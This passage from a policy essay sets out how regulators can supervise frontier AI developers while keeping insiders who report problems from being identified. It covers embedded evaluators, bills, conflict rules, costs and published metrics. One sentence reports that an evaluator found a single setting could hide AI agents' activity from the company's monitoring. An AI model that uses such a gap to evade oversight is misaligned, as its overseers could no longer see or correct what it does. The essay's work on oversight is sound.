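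The official gets an answer within days, months sooner than in the careful run. But when Fennmark claims that the extra training was trivial, he has nobody to ask, because the source has stopped logging in. A second letter can't undo the harm done by the first, and the other people who knew have seen what happened after the source reported.

### Regular access to the companies

The careful run depended on a power to demand records without saying what had prompted the demand. American agencies with subpoena power can mostly do this already, but bodies that test models by agreement can't. Wills proposes a wider power, based on bank supervision, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. The law would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision, and supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff without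 opening an investigation. Wills accepts that officials with this much discretion may use it arbitrarily. Asking every company the same fixed list of questions would reduce that risk and also protect the source.

A power that officials seldom use gives a source little cover, so the body also needs a routine. Quarterly requests are the least demanding kind. Embedded assessments are more intensive, and give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that these should run continuously, because internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. In this case, an audit in March would have missed what Fennmark did in May.

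The first trials were small. One METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found, among other flaws, that changing one setting could hide AI agents' activity from the company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI, where they couldn't query the model they were investigating. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

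One of those terms could expose insiders. Apollo Research, which is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. To request an attestation, Apollo would presumably have to tell OpenAI what it had heard, and OpenAI could then work out who said it. Apollo can avoid this by confirming the fact from records, as the Office did with the version numbers. As Charnock and colleagues point out, staff may well tell evaluators things they haven't told their managers. Every agreement of this kind should therefore state that evaluators will not name the employees they talked to.

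A proposal in Congress would put government staff in the same position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, that would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Two other bills, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations instead. None of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act hasn't passed, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after it did.

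An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have independent organisations audit developers twice a year and whenever the director of the federal testing centre asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). To protect sources, the director should order some of the extra audits at random, so that an extra audit doesn't always mean there was a tip.

Government staff don't have to work in the company's building. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that compares AI with banking and nuclear power, notes that British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. It argues that frequent reports, unscheduled questions and a team that knows the company matter more than being on site. This seems right for hiding a source, since Fennmark's problem was visible in a file that the Office could read anywhere. A resident inspector would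 be more useful for a problem that appears in no record, such as a manager who discourages people from running tests.

### The people who read the reports and the records

The Office needed someone who knew that two files labelled "F4" could describe different versions of the model. Otherwise, it would have needed the source to explain where to look, and would probably have repeated her explanation in a letter. The draft Great American AI Act shows one way Congress could pay for such staff. According to a section-by-section summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the draft authorises $100 million a year for the federal testing centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and lets the centre pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

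Sceptics reply that nobody yet knows how to do this work properly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly complains that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation gives far less detail on measurement methods and the assessors' institutions than on overriding state laws. These objections give good reason to doubt that an official can certify a model as safe, but less reason to doubt that she can tell whether a company ran a test it had promised. Many insider reports will be about broken promises of that kind.

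The people who could read such records have often worked at the companies, or live with someone who works there. LawAI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI. Charnock and colleagues therefore think that a ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical. They prefer disclosure, rotation and a waiting period before evaluators can join a company they assessed or one of its competitors. American law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined.

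Outside evaluators need similar rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

A waiting period isn't enough for intake, because the danger begins when an official recognises a friend's writing. The Office needs at least three intake officers, so that if one steps aside, two can share the work. Each should declare their former teams, shares, close friends and the employers of everyone in their household. Before a source describes anything, the inbox should let her choose which companies' former staff must not read her report. The officers should work apart from the investigators and have the right to stop a letter.

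### Rules for agencies and companies

The Office read the report because its rules required it to. The New York Legislature could impose most of this duty on the state's new AI office by changing "may review" to "shall review" for incident reports from inside a named developer. The duty would stop officials from ignoring a report because it was awkward or hard to understand. An assessment can consist of an hour's reading and a written reason for closing the report, so the duty need not turn every grievance into an inquiry, as companies might fear.

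Assessing a report does little for an insider who loses her job for making it. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for dropping the protection against retaliation that the Great American AI Act had offered, although it did create a confidential channel that any employee could use.

In the careless run, Fennmark found the source by searching its own log, and many laws against retaliation would apply only once it punished her. A ban on trying to identify a source would make the search itself an offence. Companies could reasonably object that they must be able to investigate theft. If someone copies a model's weights, the security team has to look at who opened what. The law could allow that search but forbid the company to use it to find out who contacted a regulator. It could also require the company to notify the regulator of any search that begins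 within, say, six months of an official inquiry into the same subject. Some companies would still cheat, but a false notice would be easier to prove than a manager's motive, and the Barclays case shows that a regulator can demand reports of this kind.

The last rule covers sharing reports with other agencies. Fennmark also sells F4 in Europe, and if the Office had forwarded the report to Brussels, officials there could have written the careless letter. New York's law, like California's, doesn't list the source's safety among the risks officials must weigh before passing a report on. An agreement between agencies can fill that gap. Under it, the agency sharing the report sends the facts without the source's words, attaches the list of details that nobody may repeat, and has its intake officer read any letter to the company before it goes out. The agencies also agree on when each will write,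 since two regulators that write to the same developer in the same week will look as if they heard from the same person.

### Objections from companies and sceptics

Trade secrets are the companies' most obvious worry. Evaluators who work inside a developer will overhear confidential information, and one of them may later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, limits on what leaves the building, and waiting periods. They add that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

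The risk of stolen model weights is a better objection, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Wills warns that supervisors who hold companies' secrets will attract hackers. The Office avoided most of this risk by never asking for weights, since test records and version numbers were enough. When an investigation needs the model itself, Charnock and colleagues argue that working on the company's premises is safer than sending access credentials over the internet.

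But these precautions can expose a source. If an inspector reads files on a company laptop that logs every click, the company will see her go straight to the test record of 20 April. To avoid this, she can open the records of all the year's models in the same order each time, or take away a complete set of test records and read them in private. An agreement could also require an outside firm to hold the log and release it only if someone suspects a theft. Companies will dislike the last two options, and for access to weights they would be right to insist on keeping the log themselves.

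The cost is easier to estimate. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups, according to the essay on continuous supervision. At that rate, six AI developers would need 90 to 120 officials. Assuming, as a guess, $250,000 a year for each official, the total would be about $23 million to $30 million a year. Banks usually pay for supervision through fees, and these developers could too. A body that made only quarterly requests could operate with far fewer people.

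Smaller developers could not afford much of this, and most proposals exempt them. New York's main duties, for instance, apply only to large frontier developers. But an insider at an exempt company is easier to identify, because the company receives no routine inquiries that could mask one prompted by a report, and it has fewer employees who could be the source. The Office could accept reports about companies of any size and send a short request each year to a few small ones chosen at random. These requests would do little to hide a source, so officials would have to rely more on public documents and their own tests of the company's models.

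The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and several companies have already let evaluators in. These voluntary audits are useful and faster than legislation, but they don't make an oversight body unnecessary, because the companies choose the auditors and can still limit their access. Supervision carries a risk too, since officials who spend years with a company may come to see things its way or hope to work there. A duty to assess insiders' reports partly reduces that risk by bringing in complaints that the company didn't select.

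### How an outsider could judge the system

The Office can't publish its cases in enough detail for anyone to check them, but it can publish a few numbers each year. An independent inspector with access to the files should verify those numbers.

| Measure | A reasonable target | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inquiries with no report behind them | At least three in four | Trivial letters count the same as real inquiries |
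| Time to a first reply from a person | Two working days | A quick reply may contain no useful question |
| Share of reports assessed | All, with a written reason | Officials can close reports without reading them properly |
| Known exposures of sources | None | Nobody may have looked for them |
| Sources who would report again | A rising share | Sources who suffered most may not answer |

These targets are suggestions. The first follows from simple arithmetic. If the body makes three routine inquiries for every one prompted by a report, a company that receives an inquiry can put the chance that a report prompted it at about 25 percent. The second is stricter than the EU AI Office's promise to acknowledge reports within seven working days, because a source worried about a launch in three days can't wait that long.

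The last two measures need the most care. To find exposures, the Office has to ask every source after three months and again after a year, and compare the answers with the searches that companies have disclosed. It should also publish how many sources didn't reply. If 12 of 20 sources reply and nine of them say they would report again, the Office could publish a figure of 75 percent, even though only 45 percent of all its sources said yes. With so few sources, it should combine several years of results before publishing any.

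The inspector gets all five numbers only after the harm has happened. She could also run a test in advance by giving a former company lawyer 20 of the Office's first letters, ten of them prompted by a report, and asking the lawyer to pick out those ten. The lawyer would need to have no remaining ties to the developers, and the inspector would need to remove the companies' names from the letters. A lawyer who guessed would get about ten of the 20 right. If the lawyer got 16 right, the Office should change how it writes its letters before sending another.
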